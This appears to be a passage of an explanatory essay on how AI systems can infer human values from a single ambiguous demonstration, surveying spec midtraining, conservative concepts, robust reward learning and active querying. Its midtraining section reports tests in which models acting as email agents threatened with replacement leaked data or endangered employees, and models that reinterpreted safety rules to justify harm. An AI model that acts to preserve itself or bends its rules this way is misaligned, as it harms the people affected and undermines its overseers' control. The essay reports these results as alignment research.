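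The method must also handle vague instructions. If the user says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to the same destination. A detour around the table suggests that the user meant the table. The language model found the right meaning 76.4% of the time. Of the numbers it marked as relevant, 53% were actually relevant when instructions were vague, 71% after this clarification, and 79% when instructions were clear from the start.

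Here the act and the sentence are each ambiguous alone, but the curved path helps show what to avoid, and "Stay away" helps explain why the robot should curve. On a real arm, the method reduced the robot's average regret by 44.8% compared with the simpler use of language. The reduction was 59.4% when the researchers supplied perfect marks, so the language model's errors still increased regret substantially.

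A similar comparison could help the AI interpret what Maya did. If she said only "She should have it", the AI could compare her act with leaving the wallet at the desk, and infer that Maya cared that the woman got the money straight away. But if Maya didn't use the desk only because it was further away, that inference would be wrong.

### A written explanation

Developers of language models usually train them on a huge body of text and then fine-tune them, or train them further, on examples of the behaviour they want. Those examples can leave the underlying value as uncertain as Maya's act does. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stage between the two. A Model Spec is a document describing how a model should behave. The researchers generate many documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, and train the model on them.

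In their clearest experiment, Li and colleagues took two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model that had not yet been fine-tuned, and wrote a different spec for each. Both specs contained the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for things associated with American culture. They then trained each model on documents about its own spec and fine-tuned both on the same conversations expressing the cheese preferences.

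The two models then gave different answers on topics unrelated to cheese. The first consistently preferred more affordable art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations couldn't have caused the difference, because they were identical and fitted both values equally well.

The conversations still had an effect. Models trained on the documents but given only general fine-tuning, with nothing about cheese, showed the intended values less strongly. The result held across four training runs of each kind, but Li and colleagues describe the experiment as a toy example.

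They also tested the method on a more serious problem. A language model working as a company's email agent discovered that it might be replaced, and it could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why the end may not justify the means. The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with no emails to read or tools to use.

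| Share of tests in which the model misbehaved | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning, but no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and examples | 5% | 7% |

For Qwen2.5-32B, combining the documents and the examples worked much better than using either alone. Without the documents, reaching similar performance took about 40 times as many examples for Qwen2.5-32B and 10 to 60 times as many for Qwen3-32B.

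With enough examples that included written-out reasoning, though, Qwen3-32B did as well without the documents as with them. Both versions had almost stopped misbehaving by then, so the test could no longer distinguish them. Li and colleagues caution that the documents' benefit might disappear when developers train heavily on reasoning, and that harder tests are needed to find out.

They then used the method to compare rules with explanations. Three specs contained the same five rules. The first only stated them, the second explained the values behind each one, and the third divided them into many detailed rules. The second and third were the same length, and they trained the models on equal amounts of text about each. Explanations and extra rules both reduced misbehaviour.

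Explanations did more than detailed rules to prevent one failure, in which a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. Similarly, an AI that knows only "return lost wallets" could decide that a wallet lying in plain sight isn't lost. This is harder to do if it also knows that the rule exists so that people get their property back.

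### When examples contradict the explanation

In the cheese experiment, every example fitted the explanation. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a few examples don't. Its models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world. Some models were trained on documents about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew, and others on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter. The charter never mentions price and gives priority to qualified crews that have had less work.

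The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. In new cases where the approaches conflicted, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and one that had read about cost chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This replicated the cheese result in a larger model.

Next, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that supported the opposite approach. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time, although each had already read 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about its approach. In conversation, the first model still knew the charter and endorsed it about as much as before, so a designer who only talked to the model might not have noticed the change.

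The models also had trouble following parts of the charter that the documents covered but the fine-tuning examples did not. Reading the documents raised one model's rate of following these parts from 19% to 53%, and another's from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the researchers removed the worked examples of those parts from the documents and left only descriptions, so explanations seem to be less effective without examples.

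Most of these experiments used a single invented setting and one training run per condition. Baines and colleagues used published methods and expect that AI companies have better ones. They cite two company studies with different results: one from OpenAI, in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear during later reasoning training, and one from Anthropic, in which the effects could survive later reinforcement learning.

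### What the act still contributes

One could object to all five sources that the AI is no longer learning its value from the act. In the cheese experiment, the documents, not the conversations, determined whether a model came to favour affordable or American things. If the documents had given the wrong reason, the conversations would not have revealed the mistake. Similarly, if an AI reads an essay claiming that Maya cares about need, nothing about the wallet's return will contradict that claim.

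Maya's act is evidence against values that would have made it unlikely, although the objection is right that it can't be used to choose between values that make it equally likely. Suppose the AI's list also includes self-interest, under which keeping the wallet scores 2 and the other two options score 0. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, someone with that value gives the wallet back in person only 11% of the time. If the AI starts by considering all four values equally likely, Maya's act reduces the probability of self-interest from 0.25 to 0.06. The AI has learned that she probably doesn't just keep what she finds, even though it may not know whether she acted from P, N or G.

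The experiments also show that demonstrations can contribute much of an agent's success. In the simulated houses, the agent with the learned starting point succeeded in only 20.7% of new tasks before it saw a demonstration, and in 77.3% after five. Practice had taught it what goals in a house are usually like, but it needed the demonstrations to learn which object this person wanted and where it should go. The relative contributions of earlier training and examples can differ between systems. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), in an informal study of Gemini 3 Flash, uses the same sequence of documents and then example conversations, and credits the conversations with instilling the traits robustly.

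In the trading experiment, examples mattered most when they fitted only one of the two approaches. More than 8,000 examples that fitted both left the models with whatever the documents had taught them, while 164 that fitted only one largely overrode it. Fine-tuning doesn't apply Bayes' rule, but a Bayesian learner would also learn nothing from the first kind and a great deal from the second. If the 164 examples were mistakes in the data, the models gave up a good explanation too easily, but if they showed what the person really wanted, the models were right to follow them over the documents.

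If Maya had kept the money, her act could have mattered as much as those 164 examples. It would have moved the odds by more than 12 to 1 towards self-interest and away from P, whatever an essay said about her honesty. The AI couldn't know in advance that she would return the wallet, so her act tested what it believed about her, even though it didn't distinguish P from N very well.

A designer can measure the act's contribution by running the learner without it. Xu and colleagues tested their starting point this way, and Li and colleagues tested their documents. If the AI would return the rich stranger's wallet whether or not it had seen Maya's act, that decision comes from its training or its documents. Unless Maya gave the explanation herself, the act is the AI's only source that comes directly from her, and any decision that doesn't depend on the act relies on what is true of people in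 general or on someone else's account of her.

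## Acting while several values still fit

Starting from equal priors, the AI sees one returned wallet and gives property (P) a probability of 0.26, and need (N) and gratitude (G) 0.37 each. When it finds the rich stranger's wallet and sees the poor passer-by, it will usually still have some doubt, but it has to do something. It can apply Maya's lesson cautiously, acting only in cases much like the one it saw. It can also choose its action cautiously, looking for one that turns out tolerably well whichever value she holds.

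### Keeping the concept narrow

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, suggested that an AI should learn *conservative concepts*, which are simple rules that fit the examples and include as few other things as possible. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives the example of someone who has a class of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, but 4, 14 and 28 do not. At least four rules fit these answers.

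| Rule | What it admits besides the four examples |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many numbers, including −1 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15 and 17 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 11 and 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | Nothing |

A learner that looks for the simplest rule picks the first. The last is the narrowest, but it is just a list. A conservative learner picks one of the two in the middle, depending on how much extra complexity it allows in order to exclude 9 and 15.

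The size principle also favours narrow rules, but it does so by making them more probable, and only if the examples came from the rule. A conservative learner can assign the broad rule the same probability and still act on the narrow one, because it treats doing something bad as worse than missing a good opportunity. Its choice therefore doesn't depend on whether Maya was teaching it or just happened to find a wallet.

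Narrow rules matter most when the AI is good at finding unusual ways to satisfy a rule. Hibbard's happiness machine, for example, would use animatronic figures. The simplest concept that separates smiling faces from other things in the training data might also include tiny molecular smiley faces. A conservative concept might include only smiles on real people who are feeling pleasure.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's explanation of why such extremes occur. If a goal depends on only some of the things an AI can change, the AI will often push the others to extreme values. An AI that has learned what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples and 10,000 counterexamples might therefore make extremely small ones, because they are cheaper and still count as screwdrivers.

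Counterexamples help only with problems that someone thought of. Suppose an AI has to make a burrito after seeing five burritos and five other things, none of them poisoned. The simplest rule that separates the two groups doesn't need to mention poison. If the designer adds a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a counterexample, the AI may still use ricin, and if the designer adds ricin, it may still use radioactive iodine. But none of the five original burritos contains poison of any kind, so a rule that stays close to them could exclude all these poisons without anyone listing them. The rule has to describe the burritos themselves, not pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one.

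A conservative concept relies mainly on positive examples, so it suits an AI that has seen Maya do one good thing but has no counterexamples, having never seen her refuse to do anything.

A reader of the Arbital article suggested that ordinary machine learning could do the same job by minimising

100(1 − λ) × false positive rate + (1 − λ) × false negative rate + λ × complexity.

A false positive is a counterexample that the rule wrongly admits, and a false negative is an example that it wrongly rejects. λ sets the weight given to simplicity. The rule "all odd numbers" makes no errors on the seven answers, so even a hundredfold penalty on false positives has no effect on it. With Maya's act, the AI has no counterexamples, so it can't calculate a false positive rate. The penalty applies only to mistakes that show up in the data, whereas a conservative concept is meant for mistakes that don't.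 The same reader thought that any real difference between the two would have to involve detecting ambiguity.

### Keeping to familiar methods

An AI can also be conservative about how it reaches a goal. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook the burrito, as people usually do, instead of assembling it with nanomachines. After watching people push a box across a room in a video game, it would push the box along the ground even if the planner could fly.

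Familiar methods aren't always good ones. Arbital's example of a conservative way to produce smiles is giving people existing drugs such as heroin instead of inventing new ones. Arbital claims only that this is closer to what the designers wanted than molecular smiley faces are, and it treats conservatism as one safeguard among several.

Sometimes an unfamiliar step is the best one, perhaps because it has the fewest side effects. The AI could then flag that step for the user to check before taking it. For Maya, it might hand the stranger the wallet without asking, since she has done something similar, but flag a plan to give the money to someone else.

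### Where narrow concepts fail

A narrow boundary can still contain dangerous actions, and a powerful AI that searches inside it for the best result by some measure may find one. Suppose an AI learns the narrow rule "hand found wallets back to poor owners in person" and tries to do this as often as possible. It could steal wallets from poor people and leave them on the ground to find later. Every return would fit the rule. Conservative planning should prevent this, since Maya stole nothing, but safety then depends on the planner's model of what is normal having no gaps.

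As a further safeguard, Arbital suggests treating a case as exceptional if it is the only one inside the boundary with the special property the AI was looking for. This could run into a strange problem, because everything the AI plans is special in that the AI planned it.

A boundary can also be so narrow that it permits almost nothing. Taylor and colleagues imagine an AI that counts only the 10,000 examples it was shown as screwdrivers. It can't copy any of them perfectly, so it reports that it can't make a screwdriver. The preference for simplicity normally prevents this, because a list of 10,000 objects is much longer than a rule that covers them.

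That protection is weaker with one example. If the person had said only that 3 belongs to the class, "only 3" would be the narrowest rule and also about the simplest. Maya's act has far more detail than a number, so an exact description would be a long rule, and a simple rule has to leave out most of the details. But the AI has no second example to show which details can change. If the rule requires the owner to be poor, it doesn't cover the rich stranger's wallet, and the AI leaves the wallet on the ground, which under P lets the owner down.

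If the concept is too narrow, the AI will keep refusing or flagging cases that Maya would consider obvious, but if it is too broad, the AI will act in ways that fit the concept and look nothing like what she did. A narrow concept is therefore easiest to defend when one bad action would be much worse than many missed opportunities.

Taylor and colleagues doubt whether "conservative concept" is a well-defined category. They suggest defining it as a concept that contains only unambiguously positive cases. For an AI with a list of candidate values, this could mean acting only in ways that are acceptable under every value on the list.

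### The second wallet in numbers

Suppose the AI can return the wallet to the rich stranger, give the money to the poor passer-by, or ask Maya first. These options score as follows under each of the three values.

| Value | Return it | Give to the passer-by | Ask first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P | 2 | −10 | 1 |
| N | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| G | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Giving away the stranger's money scores −10 because it is a serious wrong under P. Asking leads to the best option under every value but loses one point for the delay and the interruption.

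If approval means a score above zero, asking is the only option approved under all three values. But this test treats a score of 0 under N much like a score of −10 under P. The AI can instead compare the options by regret, which takes the size of a mistake into account.

| Action | Regret under P | Regret under N | Regret under G | Expected regret | Greatest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
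| Return it | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.74 | 2 |
| Give to the passer-by | 12 | 0 | 1 | 3.49 | 12 |
| Ask first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

The expected regrets use the probabilities 0.26, 0.37 and 0.37. For instance, returning the wallet is a mistake only under N, so its expected regret is 0.37 × 2 = 0.74.

Lazzati and Metelli sort existing methods into three families, which use these regrets differently. Let F be the feasible set, and V(π, R) the expected total reward of policy π under reward function R in the new situation. The regret of π is then

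Regret(π, R) = max_π′ V(π′, R) − V(π, R).

*Best-case* methods choose the policy that minimises

min_{R ∈ F} Regret(π, R).

In practice, this means taking any reward function that fits and doing whatever is best under it. *Worst-case* methods minimise

max_{R ∈ F} Regret(π, R).

*On-average* methods give each reward function a weight w(R) and minimise

∫_F w(R) Regret(π, R) dR.

With a short list such as P, N and G, the integral is just a weighted sum.

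The families lead to different actions with the second wallet. With a best-case method, the AI gives the money away if the method happens to pick N, and returns the wallet if it picks P or G. Under the average rule, the AI returns the wallet, with an expected regret of 0.74. Under the worst-case rule, it asks, because the regret from asking is at most 1, compared with up to 2 for returning the wallet and up to 12 for giving the money away.

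### Picking one value that fits

Lazzati and Metelli (2025) write in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that most methods in use pick one reward function. They object that these methods give no reason to think the choice will do well under the person's real reward function, and don't estimate how badly it might turn out.

Choosing the most probable value wouldn't help here, because N and G are tied. An AI that settles on one value before it acts will also never ask, because asking is not the best option under any of the three values.

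*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes a more careful way to choose. The method can first penalise reward functions that make actions nobody demonstrated look optimal, much as a conservative concept would. It then picks, from those that remain, a reward function that puts the largest gap between the demonstrators and some policy known to be much worse. If the bad policy is keeping the wallet, Maya's act scores 2 points higher than it under both P and N but only 1 point higher under G. The method would therefore reject G without choosing between P and N, the two values that differ most on the stranger's money. Lazzati and Metelli call such criteria heuristics, and think that picking the widest margin is justified mainly when the AI only has to imitate someone.

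It is reasonable to pick one value when all the values that fit lead to the same action. If the second owner were another poor woman standing nearby, the AI would hand her the wallet under P, N or G. It is also reasonable when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. A designer can look for cases where the choice of value matters by training the AI several times, so that it learns a different reward function that fits the example each time. If one version returns the wallet and another gives the money away, the example didn't determine the decision.

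### Averaging, and the trouble with equal weights

The average rule is easy to compute. Average regret is the average of the best possible scores minus the average score of what the AI does. The first part is the same whatever the AI does, so the AI can minimise average regret by choosing the policy with the highest average score. For the second wallet, the average scores are 1.26 for returning it, 1.00 for asking and −1.49 for giving the money away. In general, the AI can average all the reward functions into one and plan with that. When every reward function in the set has the same weight, Lazzati and Metelli call this average the *centroid* of the set.

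The average still depends on the weights. A designer who knows nothing about the person might limit every reward to the range from −1 to 1 and weight all reward functions in that range equally. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this common choice already favours some policies before the AI has observed anyone.

Their example amounts to a person in a room with one activity, who can stay there or move permanently to a second room with two. A policy says whether to move and which activity to choose in the second room, so there are four policies. Rewards far in the future count almost as much as immediate ones. If the three activities get random scores, the one in the first room is the best only a third of the time. The two policies that stay share that third, so each has a probability of one in six, while each policy that moves has one in three. Before observing anything, an AI with this "neutral"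 prior therefore assigns a probability of two thirds to the person wanting to move, simply because the second room has more activities.

The same thing can happen with a list of values. Suppose the designer splits N into "help whoever is nearest and in need" and "help whoever is in greatest need", and both versions score the options in the two wallet cases as N did. With equal priors on the four values, the two versions of N have a combined probability of 0.54 after Maya's act. The expected regret of returning the stranger's wallet rises to 1.08, so an AI using the average rule now asks, even though only the designer's list has changed.

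To remove the bias from their own setting, Lazzati and Metelli limit how good or bad each state can be and how much worse an action can be than the best one available, rather than limiting the rewards directly. With suitable limits, every policy that always takes the same action in a given state gets an equal share of the set.

If the person chooses optimally, the centroid gives 1 to the action they took in each state they visited and 0 to the other actions in that state. In a state the person never visited, every action gets the same score, 1 divided by the number of actions. For Maya's first wallet, giving it back in person scores 1, and using the desk or keeping the money scores 0. For the second wallet, returning it, giving the money away and asking each score one third.

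This treats every policy equally, but it doesn't help the AI decide what to do with the stranger's wallet. The earlier calculation could produce a recommendation because P, N and G contain knowledge about what people tend to care about, which the centroid deliberately leaves out. Repeating an observed action scores 1, so an AI that could choose where to go would also have a reason to seek out scenes like Maya's. Lazzati and Metelli see similar behaviour in simulations. After a person had moved across a grid and stopped, an AI using the centroid tried to repeat the same actions on a grid where the arrow controls were reversed.

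If the behaviour model is right, the centroid leads to a policy that is optimal under the person's real reward function in the environment where they acted. But the new weights can become biased again when the environment changes. The method also works so far only for small problems whose states and actions can be listed in a table. Lazzati and Metelli also note that earlier researchers considered one version of this reward, found that it could cause errors in new environments, and added further assumptions to avoid them.

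The average rule makes most sense when the designer has good reasons for the probabilities, the AI will make many similar decisions, and no single mistake would be ruinous. It can still go wrong if the AI misunderstands why it saw the act. If the AI thinks Maya was carefully teaching it, it gives N a probability of 0.88 and P only 0.02. The expected regret of giving the stranger's money away then falls below 0.4, less than half that of asking, so an AI following the average rule gives the money away. If Maya was only returning someone's property, the actual regret is 12. An observer would see mostly good decisions and an occasional terrible one. To check for this failure in advance, a designer can split or merge entries on the list, and change the AI's assumption about why it saw the act, to see whether the decision changes.

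### Preparing for the worst case

The worst-case rule doesn't use probabilities, so mistakes in them can't affect the choice of action. An AI following the rule asks Maya about the stranger's wallet even if it thinks she was a careful teacher. Lazzati and Metelli choose this rule for cases where the AI knows only that the real reward function is somewhere in the feasible set. The actual regret then can't exceed the chosen action's greatest regret over that set. If Maya holds P, N or G, and the scores are right, the regret from asking will be at most 1.

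But because the rule doesn't use probabilities, a far-fetched value counts as much as a likely one. Suppose a fourth value is included, under which Maya hates being interrupted above all else. It scores returning the wallet at 2, giving the money away at 0 and asking at −10. Asking now has a greatest regret of 12, so an AI following the rule would return the wallet, even if it thought there was only a one in a million chance that Maya holds this value. Since one act can't strictly exclude any value, someone has to decide which ones are too unlikely to include.

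Rewards in the feasible set can be arbitrarily large. Lazzati and Metelli give an example where this makes the greatest regret of every policy infinite, so the rule can't choose between policies. They therefore limit each reward to the range from −1 to 1, but acknowledge that it isn't clear what bias this introduces. The rule is also hard to compute in general.

The limit matters less for the second wallet than it might seem. The −10 under P is an assumption, since Maya's act didn't show how strongly she would object to someone giving a stranger's money away. But the AI would still ask under the worst-case rule with any score below 1, and it would still return the wallet under the average rule with any score below about 0.6.

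The worst-case rule suits decisions where a mistake would be serious or permanent, and where someone has checked that every value on the list is plausible. Giving away the stranger's money is such a decision, because the AI may not be able to get it back. When the rule fails, the AI typically does nothing useful because it treats remote possibilities as real threats. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) describes a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway and a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor in case it is lava. If removing the least likely value from the list changes the decision, the decision depended on that value.

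### Between the average and the worst case

Brown and colleagues argue that the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. A car that sees an unknown object on the road should treat it as a hazard, but a robot vacuum cleaner that sees an unknown pattern on the floor can just carry on. Their method, BROIL, therefore lets a designer choose how cautious to be, by maximising

λ × E[ψ] + (1 − λ) × CVaR_α[ψ].

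ψ measures how well a policy does under a reward function, and E[ψ] is its average over all the reward functions the AI considers. The second term, the conditional value at risk, is the average over only the worst cases, which are the worst 5% when α = 0.95. λ sets the balance between the two terms, from the worst cases alone at λ = 0 to the overall average alone at λ = 1.

One experiment used a single demonstration on a small grid of white and red cells. The person walked to the exit over white cells only, which suggested that they disliked red cells but didn't show how much. The AI drew 2,000 reward functions from its posterior. When it planned for their average, it took a shortcut through the red cells. When it considered only the worst 5% of cases and measured its performance relative to the person's route, it avoided red cells completely.

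A third version also considered the worst 5%, but measured total reward without comparing it to the demonstration. It still cut through a red cell. Some of the sampled reward functions penalised white cells nearly as heavily as red ones, so a long detour over white could also score badly. Two equally cautious AIs can therefore behave differently if only one compares its result with what the person did.

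For the second wallet, let ψ be minus the regret. Each action's average regret over the worst 5% of cases then equals its greatest regret in the table, because each of the three values has a probability well above 5%. The AI returns the wallet if λ is above about 0.79 and otherwise asks. A value with a probability of one in a million would have almost no effect on an average over the worst 5%, so BROIL is much less vulnerable to far-fetched values than the worst-case rule.

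*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to problems with continuous states and actions. Its results suggest that this kind of hedging works better than leading imitation methods when the demonstrations are ambiguous. Someone still has to choose λ in both versions, and Maya's act doesn't show how much risk she would accept on a stranger's behalf. Brown and colleagues also warn that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety, because it hedges only against uncertainty that the AI's own probabilities represent.

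### When every option is too risky

Sometimes even the most cautious option is not good enough. Lazzati and Metelli use the smallest achievable worst-case regret to measure how uninformative the evidence is for a decision. For the second wallet, this regret is 1, because the AI can ask Maya. If she were unreachable, it would be 2, and the AI would return the wallet. If the designer would not accept a regret of 2, no decision rule could lower it, and the AI would have to get more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

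Watching the person in other environments shrinks the feasible set, and as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough to remove the ambiguity. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses the environments in which a person demonstrates a task. This makes sense when changing the environment is easy compared with getting another demonstration, as it often is in a simulator. An AI that works for Maya can't arrange for her to find a rich stranger's wallet, but it can describe that situation and ask what she would do.

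## Finding what is unclear and asking about it

The AI must notice that Maya's act didn't settle the case of the rich stranger's wallet before it can ask her about it. An AI that has already chosen one value won't notice this, because that value alone doesn't show that another fitted her act equally well.

### Noticing the ambiguity

Taylor and colleagues call this problem *inductive ambiguity identification*. They want a system to detect cases its examples don't settle, and to query the user only when necessary. They illustrate the problem with the program that learned to judge brightness instead of recognising tanks. A better program would detect that its examples didn't include a case such as a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and ask how to label it.

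The tank story is probably a legend. Soares and Taylor and colleagues cite the same 1992 article, but in Soares's version the program looks for tanks hidden in woods, and in Taylor and colleagues' version it tells American tanks from Soviet ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many more versions, which also differ about the weather, and finds no original source. It traces the story to a question that Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s about early research on aerial photographs. The 1964 published account of that research mentions no such failure.

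In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes agents that made this mistake. They were trained on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the far right. When the coin was somewhere else, they ignored it and ran to the right.

A learner also has to judge which gaps in its examples matter. Soares imagines a system that asks about wind patterns for a week and differences in elevation for another. By the time it asks whether people need brains, its programmers have long since lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than altitude, but the examples may not show this. Maya's act likewise gives no evidence about wallets of another colour, wallets found on a Tuesday or wallets with rich owners, and only the last of these is worth asking her about.

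Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples. He also notes that an AI with a good enough model of people may already have the information it needs to pick the right question. The difficulty is designing it to use that information properly.

Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes another way to ask the wrong thing. Suppose the tank program has learned to classify pictures by brightness and is now testing how bright a picture must be. It shows the user random patterns of pixels at medium brightness. The user, who doesn't know what is being tested, says that none of them are tanks, and the program concludes that only very bright pictures count. Each answer was correct, but the questions only refined the brightness rule, when the program needed to find out whether a different rule also fit its examples. *Reliable prediction* mentions a partial remedy,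 which is to draw questions from a realistic model of those that might come up.

Arbital suggests several ways to look for a second idea. One is to block the concept the system has learned, train it again and see whether it finds a substantially different one. An AI that had learned "return people's property" from Maya might then learn "help the poor". Another is to generate random cases that fit the learned concept and check whether they differ systematically from the real examples. Most randomly generated wallet owners wouldn't be poor, so the poverty of the woman Maya helped would stand out. But with only one example, every other unusual detail of the scene would stand out too.

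A commenter on the Arbital page thought that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about an unfamiliar case, so the real problem was getting it to care about the answer. Another replied that designers can't take this ability for granted when the system is still using the same kind of learning to work out what a user is or wants. The first commenter agreed that early, easy inferences would have to support later, harder ones, and that designers would need to think carefully about how much to trust the early ones.

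### Answering only when the candidates agree

If the AI has a list of candidate values, it can detect ambiguity by checking whether those values imply different answers. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, made this idea a formal standard called KWIK learning. For each input x, the learner must either predict the answer to within a margin ε or output ⊥, meaning "I don't know". After a ⊥ it sees the answer. The chance that it ever makes a wrong prediction must be at most δ, and the number of times it outputs ⊥ must be limited.

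"Knows What It Knows: A Framework for Self-Aware Learning" illustrates the benefit of KWIK learning with an agent that repeatedly crosses a network of roads and wants the lowest-cost route. Each road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, with weights the agent doesn't know. The agent first takes a route that costs 13. An ordinary learner might guess that all three weights are 1, which fits everything it has seen. It would then estimate the cost of another route at 14 and never try it, although that route costs 12. A KWIK learner works out which costs follow from what it has seen. Because the third feature has never varied separately from the others, it recognises that it can't yet predict the second route's cost, and tries that route.

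For a short list of candidates, the simplest KWIK method is to keep every candidate that fits the answers so far and predict only when they all agree. With the second wallet, the AI should return it according to P and G but give the money away according to N, so it asks. If Maya says to return it, the AI drops N. It can then return any wallet in person without asking, until P and G disagree, such as when keeping the money would bring more thanks than returning it. Each question removes at least one candidate, so the AI asks at most n − 1 questions for n candidates, or two for P, N and G.

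Joshi and colleagues' weighting method would make at most one mistake with the same three candidates, but that mistake could be giving away the stranger's money. A KWIK learner avoids such mistakes by asking more questions, sometimes far more. Suppose Maya would return a wallet only if certain details were all present, and the AI doesn't know which of n possible details she requires. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can guess "no" whenever it is unsure, and will be wrong at most n + 1 times. The number of questions a KWIK learner may need grows like 2^(n/2), which is 1,024 for 20 details and over a million for 40.

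Taylor and colleagues add that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple sets of candidates, and that the guarantee holds only if one of the candidates is correct. If Maya's answer contradicts every candidate, the AI at least learns that its list was incomplete. But if her real value isn't on the list and the remaining candidates all imply the same action, the AI will take that action without asking, even if she would hate it. The simple method also assumes that her answers contain no errors, because a single mistake could permanently eliminate the right value.

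### Concept extrapolation

KWIK learning needs an initial list of candidates. Armstrong's work on *concept extrapolation* is partly about generating that list when something new turns up. Concept extrapolation means extending a concept to situations where the features it was based on no longer go together. He calls this separation *model splintering*. His example is an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them, and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The face and the word always match, so the AI has no need to distinguish them. When it later becomes able to change the text, it can produce unsmiling faces labelled "happy". It should then list the goals that are consistent with its training, such as producing smiles or producing labels, and either act cautiously with respect to all of them or rely on human feedback to choose.

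The number of possible extensions is enormous. Armstrong describes images of two handwritten digits, one above the other, that are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit would also be enough to sort the images. The AI can narrow down the possibilities with unlabelled images. If it sees many with a zero above a one, it learns that the two digits can differ and that it needs to know which one determines the label.

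This is useful to an AI with one example, because unlabelled scenes are much easier to get than Maya's judgments. By watching ordinary streets, the AI could learn that the owner of a lost wallet is usually not the person who most needs money. It would then know that Maya's act was unusual because the owner was also the person most in need, and could ask her about ownership and need before finding the stranger's wallet.

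But wallet colours and days of the week also vary, so this doesn't solve Soares's problem. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, similarly objected that the record of Bitcoin transactions grows almost every day, so there is always something new in the world, and a concept could in principle change its meaning each time. Armstrong replied that splintering happens constantly, but that an AI should ignore a sudden reversal unless the person's behaviour gives some sign of it. He also acknowledged that we use human judgment to tell which changes are relevant. The AI therefore still needs to know what people tend to care about.

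Armstrong suggests that the AI could choose cautiously by adding the logarithms of each option's scores under the candidate values. Suppose Maya has £200 of her own to divide between two causes. One candidate value counts only the money given to the first cause, and the other counts only the money given to the second. Adding the plain scores gives 200 for every division, so the AI has no reason to prefer one. Adding logarithms gives 9.2 for an even split and 5.3 for a split of £199 and £1, so the AI divides the money evenly. This works when both values can be partly satisfied. The case of the stranger's wallet allows no such compromise, and its scores of 0 and −10 don't have logarithms. Armstrong calls the method "more a placeholder than a full method" and says it doesn't really work for directly opposed values.

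### What variation across demonstrations reveals

When a person has given several demonstrations, the AI can look for gaps in them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been concentrating on the cup. Standard methods assume the first explanation. The paper's method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, treats the variation as a reason to ask.

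For each feature, such as the distance to the laptop, the robot calculates how much its value φ varies across n demonstrations:

σ² = Σ (φⱼ − φ̄)² / (n − 1),

where φ̄ is the average. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the researchers first simulate people who attend to each feature and people who ignore it, to find out how much variation to expect in each case. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to find the set of features that the person most probably neglected. It tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations that take this into account.

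The robot then learns from both sets, but gives each feature more weight in the set where the person was probably paying attention to it. It therefore learns about the laptop mostly from the new demonstrations, and about everything else mostly from the old ones.

In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then got up to five more. With one neglected feature, it recovered the person's reward function better than robots that asked about features at random. The researchers also added four irrelevant objects, including an apple and a fork. A person who doesn't care about apples will pass them at varying distances, so the robot would have asked about them too. To prevent this, a language model first removed features people were unlikely to care about.

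They then tested the questions on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person gave new demonstrations after a plain request, after watching the robot carry out the task as it currently understood it, and after the robot named the feature it was unsure about. On a scale where the possible rewards run from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on average when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 after the plain request and by 0.016 after the robot's own attempt.

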